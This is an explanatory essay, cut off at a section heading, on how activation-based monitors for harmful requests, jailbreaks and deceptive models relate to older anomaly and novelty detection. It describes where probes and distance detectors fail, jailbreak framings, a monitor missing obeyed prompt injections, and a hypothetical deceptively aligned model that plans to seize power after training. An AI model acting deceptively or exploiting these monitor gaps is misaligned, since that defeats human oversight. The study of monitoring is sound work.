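# How Far Alignment Research Rediscovers Older Work on Anomaly and Novelty Detection

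## The older field, the newer one, and what counts as rediscovery

Anomaly detection is the branch of statistics and machine learning for finding observations that don't fit the pattern of normal data, such as a fraudulent card payment, a cracked part on an assembly line, or an intruder's traffic on a company network. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, date the first formal definitions of "discordant observations" to the nineteenth century.

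AI alignment research is much younger than anomaly and novelty detection. It tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and part of it now involves monitoring large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for harmful requests, deception and planted triggers. A common method is to run a small detector on the numbers the model computes internally. Whether this work reinvents the older field, as some critics charge, depends on the method and the paper. The two fields also use different words for the same things, so any comparison has to start with the vocabulary.

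### What the older field flags, and from what data

Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as "an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality". To make that exact, they treat normality as a probability distribution with a density p⁺(x), which is high where normal data are common and low where they are rare. The anomalies are the points of low density:

A = { x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ }

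Here τ is a threshold that someone has to choose. Nobody knows p⁺ except in a few settings, such as where a known law of physics gives it, so the builder of a detector estimates either p⁺ or only the boundary of its dense region from data. This works if normal data bunch together, whether or not anomalies do.

Some authors distinguish anomalies from outliers and novelties, and Ruff and colleagues illustrate the difference with cats. If cats are normal, a dog is an anomaly, because a different process produced it. A cat of a rare breed is an outlier, a genuine but improbable member of the normal class. A cat of a newly created breed is a novelty, and the right response is to update the idea of normal. Ruff and colleagues then stop using these distinctions, since the methods for finding all three are usually the same.

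Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sort the field by task instead, using four criteria. The first is whether the change to be flagged is in how the input looks (a covariate shift) or in the kind of thing it shows (a semantic shift). The others are whether the normal data form one class or several, whether the system must also classify normal inputs correctly, and whether the detector gets a training set first or all the data at once. These criteria yield five tasks, which the paper illustrates with standard image collections.

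| Task | What the builder has | What the detector should flag | Typical test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anomaly detection | Normal examples, treated as one group | Anything that departs from them, in look or in kind | One handwritten digit is normal, the other nine are anomalies |
| Novelty detection | Normal examples from one or more classes | Members of new classes | Six digits are normal, the other four are novel |
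| Open set recognition | Labelled examples from several classes | Members of new classes, while still naming the known ones | The same split, plus accuracy on the six known digits |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection | Labelled examples from several classes | Inputs from another distribution, usually new classes, with no loss of accuracy on the known ones | One photo collection is normal, a different collection is foreign |
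| Outlier detection | The whole data set, strays included | The strays | One digit, with a few others mixed in |

Usage in the literature is looser than in the table. Many authors treat "outlier detection" as a synonym for anomaly detection, and some of the work that Yang and colleagues survey distinguishes novelty detection from anomaly detection by training data alone. In that work, a novelty detector is trained only on data assumed to be normal, while an anomaly detector may also be trained on some known anomalies. This distinction is the most useful one for comparing old detectors with new ones, because it concerns what data the builder has to collect.

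The name "OOD detection" appeared only in 2017. Yang and colleagues complain that the five topics "are developing in isolation", and conclude that open set recognition and OOD detection address the same problem but are usually benchmarked differently. So researchers in the older field were already duplicating each other's work before alignment researchers took up the problem.

The habits do matter, though. In his lecture course *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2021) argues that OOD tests are usually the easier kind, because two image collections differ in overall statistics as well as in subject. They also rarely match a real use, since a system that reads handwritten postcodes, for example, is unlikely to be given pictures of clothing. His own example of the harder problem is a classifier for 54 classes of stream insects. It was about 90% accurate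 on those classes, but the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and field samples also contain pebbles, leaves and trash. In 2011 a simple method for separating new classes from the known 54 had an error rate of about 20%, and he judged the classifier unusable until someone solved that problem.

### A request to a chatbot

Suppose someone types this into a chatbot: "Write a program that copies the saved passwords from my colleague's browser and sends them to me." The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its many layers then computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. These vectors are called activations, and the model has to compute them anyway to produce a reply.

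Text-level guardrails such as Llama Guard, a separate classifier model, work only on the prompt and the output. An activation monitor takes the model's activation vectors as its input. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that this access has a drawback, because the monitor depends on how one particular version of the model arranges its activations.

The commonest activation monitor is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the version that Google DeepMind researchers tested for spotting requests for help with cyberattacks. In its simplest form it works like this. Take the activation vectors x₁, …, xₙ of the n tokens at one layer near the middle of the model. Multiply each by a fixed vector of weights w and average the results:

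f = (w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ) / n

The detector adds a constant b to the weighted sum, converts the result into a score between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold τ. To train it, researchers collect requests, label each harmful or harmless, run them through the language model, and adjust the weights w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible.

The score should be high on the password request and low on "How does a browser store my saved passwords, and how can I protect them?" even though the two share most of their important words. Kramár and colleagues chose the cyber domain partly because harmful requests there so closely resemble ordinary defensive ones.

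Probes are attractive because they need little computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do significant harm. The probes matched medium-sized language models doing the same job, with roughly a millionth of the computation. Findings by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that Google runs in Gemini, its public chatbot. Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short requests did badly on long ones. This is a case of distribution shift, where the data a detector is used on differ from the data it was trained on.

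### Counting the errors

A score becomes an alarm only once somebody sets the threshold, and every setting trades one kind of error for another. The true positive rate is the share of harmful requests that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. With invented counts for a test on 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the trade looks like this:

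| Threshold | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 190 of 200 | 200 of 1,000 | 95% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 160 of 200 | 50 of 1,000 | 80% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 80 of 200 | 10 of 1,000 | 40% | 1% |

Researchers often want one number for the detector as a whole, whatever the threshold. The usual choice is the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

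AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

If two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The harmful request scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. If 8% of harmless requests score above every harmful one and the other 92% score below every harmful one, the AUROC is 0.92. But any threshold that keeps the false positive rate to 5% falls inside that top 8%, so it flags no harmful requests.

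*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar result. Gao monitored an AI agent, a language model that uses software tools, just after it had read a tool's output containing planted malicious instructions. The monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold fixed beforehand to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it flagged none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. Gao had wanted 40 such cases and treats the evidence as thin. Part of the difficulty is whether errors are counted by attempt or by case, since a monitor that errs on 5% of single attempts, independently each time, raises at least one false alarm in 40% of ten-attempt cases.

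McKenzie and colleagues' probes show a milder version of the same gap. The best one had an AUROC above 0.95 on development data, but at a 1% false positive rate it flagged only 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model they compared it with flagged 55%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, consider ordinary AUROC unreliable for this reason and compute a variant that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic researchers set thresholds so that their system refused 0.1% of a collection of chatbot conversations.

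Comparisons between old and new results can mislead because researchers differ on which class counts as positive. OOD researchers often report the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". Yang and colleagues describe a convention that counts normal data as positive, so the figure is the share of anomalies accepted as normal when the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs. Dietterich counts anomalies as positive, so for him it is the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged when the detector finds 95% of the anomalies. The AUROC is the same under both conventions, but the false positive rate can differ greatly.

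### Learning what is normal, or learning what is bad

The password request could set off an alarm in two ways. The first is to collect many ordinary requests, record their activations, and flag any request whose activations lie far from them. The simplest measure of "far" is the Mahalanobis distance, which scales the distance from the average by how much the data vary in each direction. The second is to collect both harmful and harmless requests and train a probe to tell them apart.

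Anomaly detection has mostly followed the first route, for reasons that Ruff and colleagues give. Labelled anomalies are scarce, and the few available seldom represent everything that could go wrong. Collecting examples of a machine's failures, for instance, could mean wrecking expensive equipment. Ruff and colleagues also argue that when both classes are well represented in the training data, the task is ordinary classification rather than anomaly detection in the strict sense.

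That argument depends partly on bad examples being scarce, as they were for an engineer in a factory, but language models can now produce them easily. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probes on about 70,000 prompts, all written by language models from a set of written rules. Half were attempts to get information about building biological weapons. These examples may not be representative, however. A probe learns little about stolen passwords from some 35,000 prompts about biological weapons, and an attacker has every reason to write something that the rules did not cover.

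A detector trained on normal data may flag a harmless request in a rare dialect and pass a harmful one in everyday words, because it measures rarity rather than harm. It also becomes less accurate when ordinary traffic changes, and its training data may be contaminated, since past user requests probably include some harmful ones that nobody noticed. A detector trained on examples of harmful requests avoids confusing rarity with harm, but it won't necessarily detect a new kind of harm.

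Outlier exposure, a technique from OOD detection, adds known outliers to the training data. Yang and colleagues report that this makes detection much better, but that the results depend heavily on how closely the added outliers resemble those that occur in practice.

Which older work counts as a predecessor depends on the method. A monitor that flags unusual activations builds on anomaly detection or repeats it. A probe trained on harmful and harmless prompts is a supervised classifier, so its closest predecessors may well be in text classification.

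### Four relations between a newer work and an older one

Borrowing with credit is the easiest relation to establish. It holds when the newer paper cites the older work where it introduces the method. Kramár and colleagues do this twice. They credit linear probes to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. They also run a probe that needs little compute before a language model that needs much more, and they trace this kind of cascade to a 2001 paper by Paul Viola and Michael Jones.

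Renaming is harder to detect because the same method appears under different names. One can test for it by writing both methods as formulas and checking whether they rank the same inputs in the same order. For instance, ranking points by Mahalanobis distance is equivalent to fitting a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution to the data and ranking points by how improbable they are under it. A paper that presented either as an alternative to the other would be presenting the same method under another name. Renaming need not involve concealment. Yang and colleagues list "open category detection" and "open set learning" as other names for open set recognition.

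Independent rediscovery requires the same match of substance, and also that the later researchers did not draw on the earlier work, which is harder to show. The best evidence is their own account. Without one, independence is supported by the absence of a traceable connection, meaning that the later paper does not cite the earlier work, shares no authors with it, and cites no intermediate paper that carried the idea across.

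A search can support a claim that work is new but can't prove it, because the search may have missed something. The practical test is to state exactly what the newer work adds, and then to look for it in older work. McKenzie and colleagues tried a probe that averages the scores in every fixed-length window of consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. To the best of their knowledge, nobody had used this for activation probing. Kramár and colleagues later added in a footnote that taking a maximum over local windows was well established in text classification, with precedents from 2011 and 2014. Both statements can be true, because the operation was old but its use on activations was new, as were the measurements of how well it worked there.

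The sociologist Robert Merton thought rediscovery was ordinary in science. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote of thousands of recorded cases of multiple discovery, in which scientists made the same discovery independently, sometimes years apart. He cited a list of some 150 that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had compiled in 1922, and noted that scholars had repeatedly rediscovered the fact of multiple discovery itself. In his account, rediscovery happens when an earlier finding gets lost in the scientific literature and someone has to make it again. In 1961 he had gone further and hypothesized that all discoveries are in principle multiples, in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. The statistician Stephen Stigler told Kolata (2006), in *Pity the Scientist Who Discovers the Discovered*, that rediscovery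 occurs in every scientific field.

Lists of cases show that rediscovery happens, though they are little help in estimating how often. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure the rate. A 1966 survey of scientists implies that competitors beat researchers to publication on about 2.5% of projects, and a near-complete record of work on protein structures gives 2.9%. At those rates, a typical idea would have a better-than-even chance of going unrepeated for twenty years. Obviously important ideas attract many more people, and at a rate of 10% a year that chance falls to 12%.

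Detecting bad inputs to a widely used system is a problem of the second sort, so rediscovery there would not be surprising. But these counts mostly concern people working at the same time. Rediscovery decades later also requires that the later group missed the published record, and this has to be shown in each case.

A missing citation does not show that an author has rediscovered an idea. Researchers stop citing ideas that have become common knowledge, which sociologists of science call obliteration by incorporation. Kramár and colleagues, for example, describe a probe as a small logistic regression classifier without saying where logistic regression comes from, but this does not suggest that they think they invented it. An author may also have learned a method from a textbook, a colleague or software.

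Similarity does not prove independence either. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) remarks that Anthropic and Google DeepMind "independently published" strikingly similar designs that month, in which probes that need little compute screen all traffic and more compute-intensive models check what the probes flag. But the Google DeepMind paper cites the earlier study by Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, both for cascades and for one of the probe designs it uses as a baseline. At least part of the resemblance is therefore credited borrowing rather than one of Merton's multiples, in which different people make the same discovery independently.

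## Rejecting harmful requests by their distance from normal ones

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tried to screen out harmful requests by measuring how far a language model's activations on them lay from its activations on ordinary requests. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which was introduced in 1936. Work published between those dates shows how the method passed from anomaly detection to alignment research.

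### Distance when measurements go together

The problem of comparing skulls by their measurements led the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis (1936), in *On the generalized distance in Statistics*, to a distance that allows for the way measurements vary together. For a point x, let μ be the mean of the data and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how strongly each pair varies together. The squared distance is

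d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

If the measurements are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, this is ordinary squared distance. Otherwise, a step in a direction where the data vary little counts for more than an equally long step in a direction where they vary a lot.

In an invented collection of skulls, length and breadth are each measured in standard deviations from the average. Their correlation is 0.9, so long skulls tend to be broad. For a skull with length a and breadth b, the formula becomes d² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19.

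| Skull | Length | Breadth | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large, of the usual shape | +2 | +2 | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| Medium-sized, of an odd shape | +1 | −1 | 1.41 | 4.47 |

The odd skull is closer to the mean in ordinary distance but is much more of an outlier. If the measurements follow a Gaussian distribution, about 12% of skulls are at least as unusual as the large one, and about one in 22,000 is at least as unusual as the odd one.

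In 1947 the statistician Harold Hotelling turned this quadratic formula into an alarm for quality control, in work that grew out of wartime tests of bombsights. The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* gives his statistic for the average x̄ of n items and a target μ₀:

T² = n(x̄ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x̄ − μ₀)

With n = 1, T² is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the target. PRIMER-e's *Classical multivariate control chart* describes how an engineer plots T² over time and treats the process as out of control when a value passes an upper limit. For Gaussian data with a known covariance, T² follows a chi-squared distribution, so the engineer can set the limit to give an acceptable false positive rate. For two measurements and a rate of 5%, the limit is 5.99. The odd skull, at 20, would exceed it, but the large one, at 4.2, would not. Hotelling's chart already had every part of a modern distance-based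 monitor except the activations.

His limit encloses the normal data in an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions, which is a poor fit if normal data form a ring or several separate clumps. One-class classifiers can draw boundaries of almost any shape. Bernhard Schölkopf, John Platt and colleagues published one in 1999. It uses a kernel, a function that implicitly places each point in a space of many more dimensions, and finds the flat surface there that separates the data from the origin by the widest margin. A setting called ν caps the share of training points that may fall on the wrong side. David Tax and Robert Duin, in a paper of 2004, instead enclosed the data in the smallest possible sphere, with centre c and radius R:

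minimise R² + C(ξ₁ + … + ξₙ), subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here φ(xᵢ) is the position of a point after the kernel moves it, ξᵢ measures how far the point lies outside the sphere, and C sets the penalty for doing so. With the widely used Gaussian kernel, the two methods can produce the same boundary. Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, count both among the common ways of finding outliers. They add that popular outlier methods suit tables of measurements, so photographs have to be converted first.

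### From image networks to an assistant

A trained neural network does that conversion as a matter of course. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, took an existing image classifier and recorded f(x), the activations just before its final layer, for every training image. They computed a mean μ_c for each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes together, and scored a new image by its distance from the nearest class:

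M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

A low score marks the image as foreign. Lee and colleagues had a reason to expect ellipses to describe the classes well enough. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes share a covariance, the probability of each class given the features has the same form as the output of a standard classifier's final layer. Features trained to suit such a layer might therefore be roughly Gaussian, though the argument doesn't prove that they are.

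In one test, Lee and colleagues used a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with images of house numbers as the foreign ones. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, the distance alone detected 54.5% of the foreign images, compared with 32.5% for the classifier's own confidence and 86.6% for ODIN, a refined version of the confidence score. The distance method's detection rate rose to 96.4% when they altered each image very slightly to raise its score before measuring it and combined the distances from several layers.

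*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a version of the distance with no class information did almost as well as the original on image networks. It therefore matters little that requests to a chatbot don't come sorted into classes as photographs of cats and trucks do.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used this version without classes in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The detector is a side experiment in a paper mostly about training an assistant on people's preferences. They had two sets of conversations from paid crowdworkers. In the "helpfulness" set, the workers asked the assistant for help with text-based tasks. In the "harmlessness" set, they tried to provoke it into doing harm, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery.

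The researchers took an activation vector for each prompt from one layer of the language model, and fitted μ and Σ to the helpfulness prompts only. They then scored unseen prompts of both kinds. Their preferred score subtracts a second Mahalanobis distance, computed with Σ_diag, a copy of the covariance matrix that keeps each measurement's variance and discards the correlations:

score(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) − (x − μ)ᵀ Σ_diag⁻¹ (x − μ)

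The large skull scores 4.2 − 8 = −3.8, and the odd one scores 20 − 2 = 18. Similarly, large activations alone don't raise a prompt's score. A prompt scores high only if its activations break the correlations usual among helpful prompts.

Detection was better in larger models and best in the middle layers. Without any harmful examples, the highest AUROC was about 0.85, from a model with 52 billion parameters. Giving the detector ten harmful prompts raised it to 0.94. With ten examples, a model with only 13 million parameters reached 0.86, about the same as the model 4,000 times larger had reached with none.

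Bai and colleagues thought the method's main advantage was that it did not depend on the particular harmful content, but they acknowledged that it was less accurate on this task. An AUROC of 0.85 is also far below what a public chatbot needs, since it should refuse very few ordinary requests. The test had a weakness similar to one Dietterich found in tests on image collections. Crowdworkers produced the two sets under different instructions, so a detector could separate them partly by differences in tone or subject unrelated to harm.

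Bai and colleagues credit the recent work they borrowed from, but their credit does not go back very far. They cite Lee and colleagues for the distance, and other recent papers for subtracting a second distance and for using known outliers. Stanislav Fort, who carried out this part of the research, had applied the distance to large image models a year earlier, with Ren and Lakshminarayanan, in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Bai and colleagues write that Lee and colleagues "first proposed to fit a simple model to training examples". That may be right for the activations of deep classifiers, but for detection in general, Hotelling's chart did exactly this about seventy years earlier.

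### Detectors that also use harmful examples

Several detectors from 2026 still measure how far a request is from normal ones, but they also use harmful data. They mainly target jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, watch the activations while the model is writing its reply. They fit one mean and covariance to 8,000 benign instructions and another to 10,000 malicious ones. For each new token, at each of eight layers, they compute

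r = d²(benign) − d²(malicious)

so that r rises as the activations move away from the benign centre and towards the malicious one. They smooth r over tokens and layers, and if it stays above a threshold for three tokens running, the system pauses and a language model reads the text and decides whether to stop.

Liu and colleagues call this "training-free", and it does leave the language model's weights unchanged, but the score depends on 18,000 labelled examples. For a single token and layer, if you fit a Gaussian to each class, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is r/2 plus a constant, so ranking by r is the same as ranking by quadratic discriminant analysis, a long-established statistical classifier.

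The whole system, including the language model's second opinion, stopped an average of 95% of attacks across twelve kinds of jailbreak on four open models, with a false positive rate below 1.5% on 450 harmless prompts. Liu and colleagues added the second opinion because closeness in the geometry "does not strictly equate to semantic maliciousness".

Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, use neighbours instead of centres. They store the activations of about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious inputs, both text and images. For a new input, they find the nearest stored neighbours at each of 3 to 11 layers, depending on the setting, and calculate the share that are malicious. The score is the average of these shares across the layers. They credit an earlier detector, RCS, with the central idea, and say that using nearest neighbours on activations is not their contribution.

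Azov and colleagues' results varied a great deal with the underlying model. On Microsoft's Phi-3.5, the detector caught all 646 attacks delivered through images, but it also flagged 11% of harmless visual inputs and missed 39% of text jailbreaks. On Google's Gemma-3, it missed all 140 malicious instructions from one source, all of which the Phi-3.5 version caught. The researchers had chosen thresholds to keep false positives to 0.1% on their validation data, but on new text the rate for Gemma-3 was 6%.

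The nearest of the three to the older approach is FrameShield, which Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, built for jailbreaks that keep a harmful goal and change how the request presents it, for example as a scene in a film script. They first train a small network to split a prompt's activations into one vector for the goal and another for the framing. FrameShield then works on the framing vectors alone:

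1. Compute the mean and covariance for about 1,200 benign prompts.
2. Rescale the space so that benign prompts vary equally in every direction.
3. Discard the directions that originally accounted for 80% of the benign variance.
4. Take the squared length of what remains, and flag the prompt if it exceeds the 95th percentile expected for benign prompts.

The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance with the most variable directions left out. On the skulls, it would measure shape but not size, so the large skull would score 0 and the odd one 20.

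These four steps need no harmful prompts, but Farzam and colleagues train the network that produces the framing vectors on both harmful and benign material. One version of FrameShield also uses harmful prompts to choose which layer to read. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, that choice raised accuracy from 58% to 80%, and on a Qwen2.5 model of the same size, from 79% to 94%. On Llama 3 it lowered accuracy from 82% to 76%, which Farzam and colleagues attribute to difficulties training their network.

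Only the version of Bai and colleagues' detector that was trained without harmful prompts is novelty detection in the strict sense. TrajGuard and SALLIE are supervised classifiers that compute distances, and FrameShield is a novelty detector that uses a representation shaped partly by harmful examples. Strict novelty detection could catch kinds of harm that nobody had thought to collect examples of. The later detectors lose some of this advantage but are more accurate.

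### Unusual, out of distribution and harmful

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, doubt that the strict version could work as claimed even on images. A distance score measures whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, but the user wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution. Li and colleagues argue that these are separate questions, and that classifiers are not trained to learn features that would make the answers agree.

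Their simplest experiment used a small network trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart. They then tested whether the Mahalanobis score could flag dogs, which belong to none of the three classes. Its AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. Telling the three classes apart had not required the features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the activations for the two animals largely overlapped.

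If the features of normal and foreign images overlap, no distance formula can help. To measure how often this happens in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both kinds of image, though a real detector would never have the foreign ones. Even this classifier made errors on the harder collections. They also found errors where the features did differ, but the differences were lost among hundreds of irrelevant features. When they used the foreign images to choose the most useful directions, the Mahalanobis score improved by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one foreign collection made detection worse on others, so nobody could have chosen them in advance.

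Li and colleagues also report a result that seems to conflict with the skull example. Lee and colleagues had found that the Mahalanobis distance beat ordinary distance on image features. Using a larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the fitted covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike. As they did so, the Gaussian described the normal data less well, but detection steadily improved. Allowing for correlations is clearly right for measuring how improbable a point is under a Gaussian distribution, but whether it helps detect foreign inputs depends on where those inputs lie.

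*TrajGuard* reports a similar pattern in language models. At the end of a jailbreak prompt, before the model began its reply, its activations often lay in the benign region, and they separated from benign activations only as the model wrote. A distance computed on the prompt alone would have missed these attacks.

The objection is clearer when unusual inputs are distinguished from out-of-distribution ones. An input is *unusual* if it has low probability under the normal distribution p. It is *out of distribution* if it came from another source, with distribution q. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it did depend on the ratio q(x)/p(x). Knowing p alone does not determine this ratio, so the problem affects even density models that estimate p directly. Li and colleagues give the example of two Gaussian curves of variance 1, the normal one centred on 0 and the foreign one on 2. The ratio is then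 e^(2x − 2). A value of −3 is very unusual, but it is about 3,000 times as likely under the normal curve as under the foreign one. A value of 2 is less unusual, but it is about seven times as likely under the foreign curve as under the normal one.

A request is *harmful* if a helpful answer would do damage. This depends on what the answer would let somebody do, and neither p nor q contains that information. The three properties can occur in almost any combination:

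| Request to a general-purpose chatbot | Unusual? | Out of distribution? | Harmful? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A regular user asks how to re-quill a harpsichord | Yes | No | No |
| A newly connected school sends ordinary algebra questions | No | Yes | No |
| A regular user asks, in plain programming terms, for code to steal a colleague's passwords | Possibly not | No | Yes |
| An attacker's software sends a string of gibberish that disables the model's refusals | Yes | Yes | Yes |

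In Bai and colleagues' test, the harmful prompts came from a separate data collection and were also unlike the helpful ones. Because the test's design made these properties mostly occur together, the AUROC of 0.85 can't show which one the detector responded to. A better test would add harmless prompts from a third source and count how many the detector rejected.

For some purposes, it is enough to detect that a request is unusual. Bai and colleagues suggest that the method could help a coding assistant reject requests that aren't about code, since the developer wants to reject whatever differs from the normal data. The same behaviour is a fault in a general assistant, because people expect it to handle new subjects. Researchers who use distance scores on models with planted quirks are instead trying to detect an unusual process inside the model.

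### What larger models changed

The dog experiment used a small network that had seen three kinds of object. A network that has already learned a great deal about dogs should do better, and Fort and colleagues had shown in 2021 that it does. They worked on "near" OOD detection, in which the foreign classes resemble the normal ones. Their main test took the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 as normal and the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as foreign. They started with a vision transformer, a type of network then new to image work. It had already trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of labelled photographs. They trained it further on the normal classes and applied the same Mahalanobis score as Lee and colleagues. This raised the best AUROC from about 0.85 to 0.96, about what they managed themselves by eye.

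Size and pretraining did not fully explain the result. An older type of network with the same pretraining reached only 0.82, or 0.90 in a larger version. A transformer pretrained without labels reached 0.89, against 0.93 for one pretrained with labels, although their accuracy on the normal classes was similar. ImageNet-21k also covers a vast range of animals and vehicles, so the "foreign" classes were hardly new to the network. This partly answers Li and colleagues' objection, because a model trained on such broad data has features for most of the inputs a detector will receive. Large language models have similarly broad training in text, which fits Bai and colleagues' finding that larger models gave better detection.

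Li and colleagues found that scale helps, but slowly. In a difficult test on ImageNet, even the largest model they tried, pretrained on internet-scale data, left an error of more than 5% that no method based on its features could remove. The best existing scores also fell well short of what those features allowed.

Older outlier methods have worked fairly well on the outputs of modern networks. Diers and Pigorsch used an Isolation Forest, a method from 2008 that repeatedly splits the data at random and treats points isolated after few splits as outliers. They fitted it to the class probabilities that image classifiers produce, a cruder summary than the activations, and compared it with methods designed for OOD detection. On average over five normal collections, it misclassified 26% of foreign images, against 25% for ODIN and 30% for plain confidence. It did much worse with the hundred classes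 of CIFAR-100 as normal, where its AUROC was 0.71, against 0.86 for both ODIN and plain confidence. Diers and Pigorsch also remark that OOD researchers had paid little attention to the outlier literature, although the textbook definition of an outlier, an observation so deviant that it suggests a different mechanism, already describes their problem.

The largest gains in these studies came from using known outliers. Diers and Pigorsch cut the average error to 14% with a supervised classifier whose only outlier examples were photographs of food. Fort and colleagues raised their AUROC from 0.96 to 0.987 with one image from each outlier class. Bai and colleagues' ten harmful prompts had a similar effect.

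It is less clear how far such gains extend to new kinds of outlier. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network correctly placed bottles and cans in the "anything else" class, but it often failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. A harmful request poses the same difficulty if it resembles ordinary requests more than it resembles the developer's harmful examples.

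## Flagging outputs produced for unusual reasons

A distance score can reject a bad request only if the request looks unlike good ones. But a model can also, for a bad reason, give an acceptable-looking answer to an ordinary request, and then the problem can't be detected from the request or the answer. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to catch such cases from what happens inside the model. Paul Christiano proposed it in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer.

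### The diamond and the cameras

In Christiano's example, several cameras point at a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. It may predict pictures of a diamond because the diamond will stay where it is, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. The owner wants to tell these cases apart but can't do so from the predicted pictures.

The proposal has three steps:

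1. Collect trusted data, meaning situations in which the diamond appeared safe and really was.
2. Find an explanation of why the model predicts a diamond in those situations. This is the "normal reason".
3. When the model predicts a diamond in a new situation, check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If it doesn't, raise an alarm.

This approach is appealing because nobody has to describe the tampering beforehand. Suppose the cameras normally show a diamond because they pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames, the pictures stay the same, but that explanation no longer applies because the arrangement of atoms was not stable.

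An ordinary detector looks for unusual inputs, whereas Christiano wanted to find inputs that the model handles in an unusual way. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu, who developed the idea with Christiano, gave the example of a model that has learned to add. If the model receives larger numbers than any in its training data but adds them by the same method, the detector should not flag them.

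ARC also hoped to catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because that serves some other goal, and stops when it can get away with it. Filan objected that such a model might be acting for its usual reason even when it stops behaving well. It might check the date each day, planning to seize power on day 50. If training stopped on day 40, every check in training would have led to good behaviour. Xu replied that any explanation of the good behaviour has to include the fact that the check always found it was before day 50. That is no longer true on day 50, so the explanation fails.

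Xu acknowledged that this reply has a drawback, because a model that had only seen earlier dates would also set off the alarm on reaching 2024. He thought false alarms were manageable as long as new cases come from the same source as the trusted data. He suggested that a detector with a million trusted examples could flag every new mechanism and still have a false positive rate of about one in a million. That rate is reasonable for any single mechanism, since a more common one would probably have appeared already, but it is too low if there are many rare ones. A standard estimate due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good puts the chance that the next case involves a new mechanism at roughly the number of mechanisms seen exactly once, divided by the number of examples. If 10,000 mechanisms had each appeared once in the million examples, the detector would flag about 1% of harmless cases.

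### What counts as a reason

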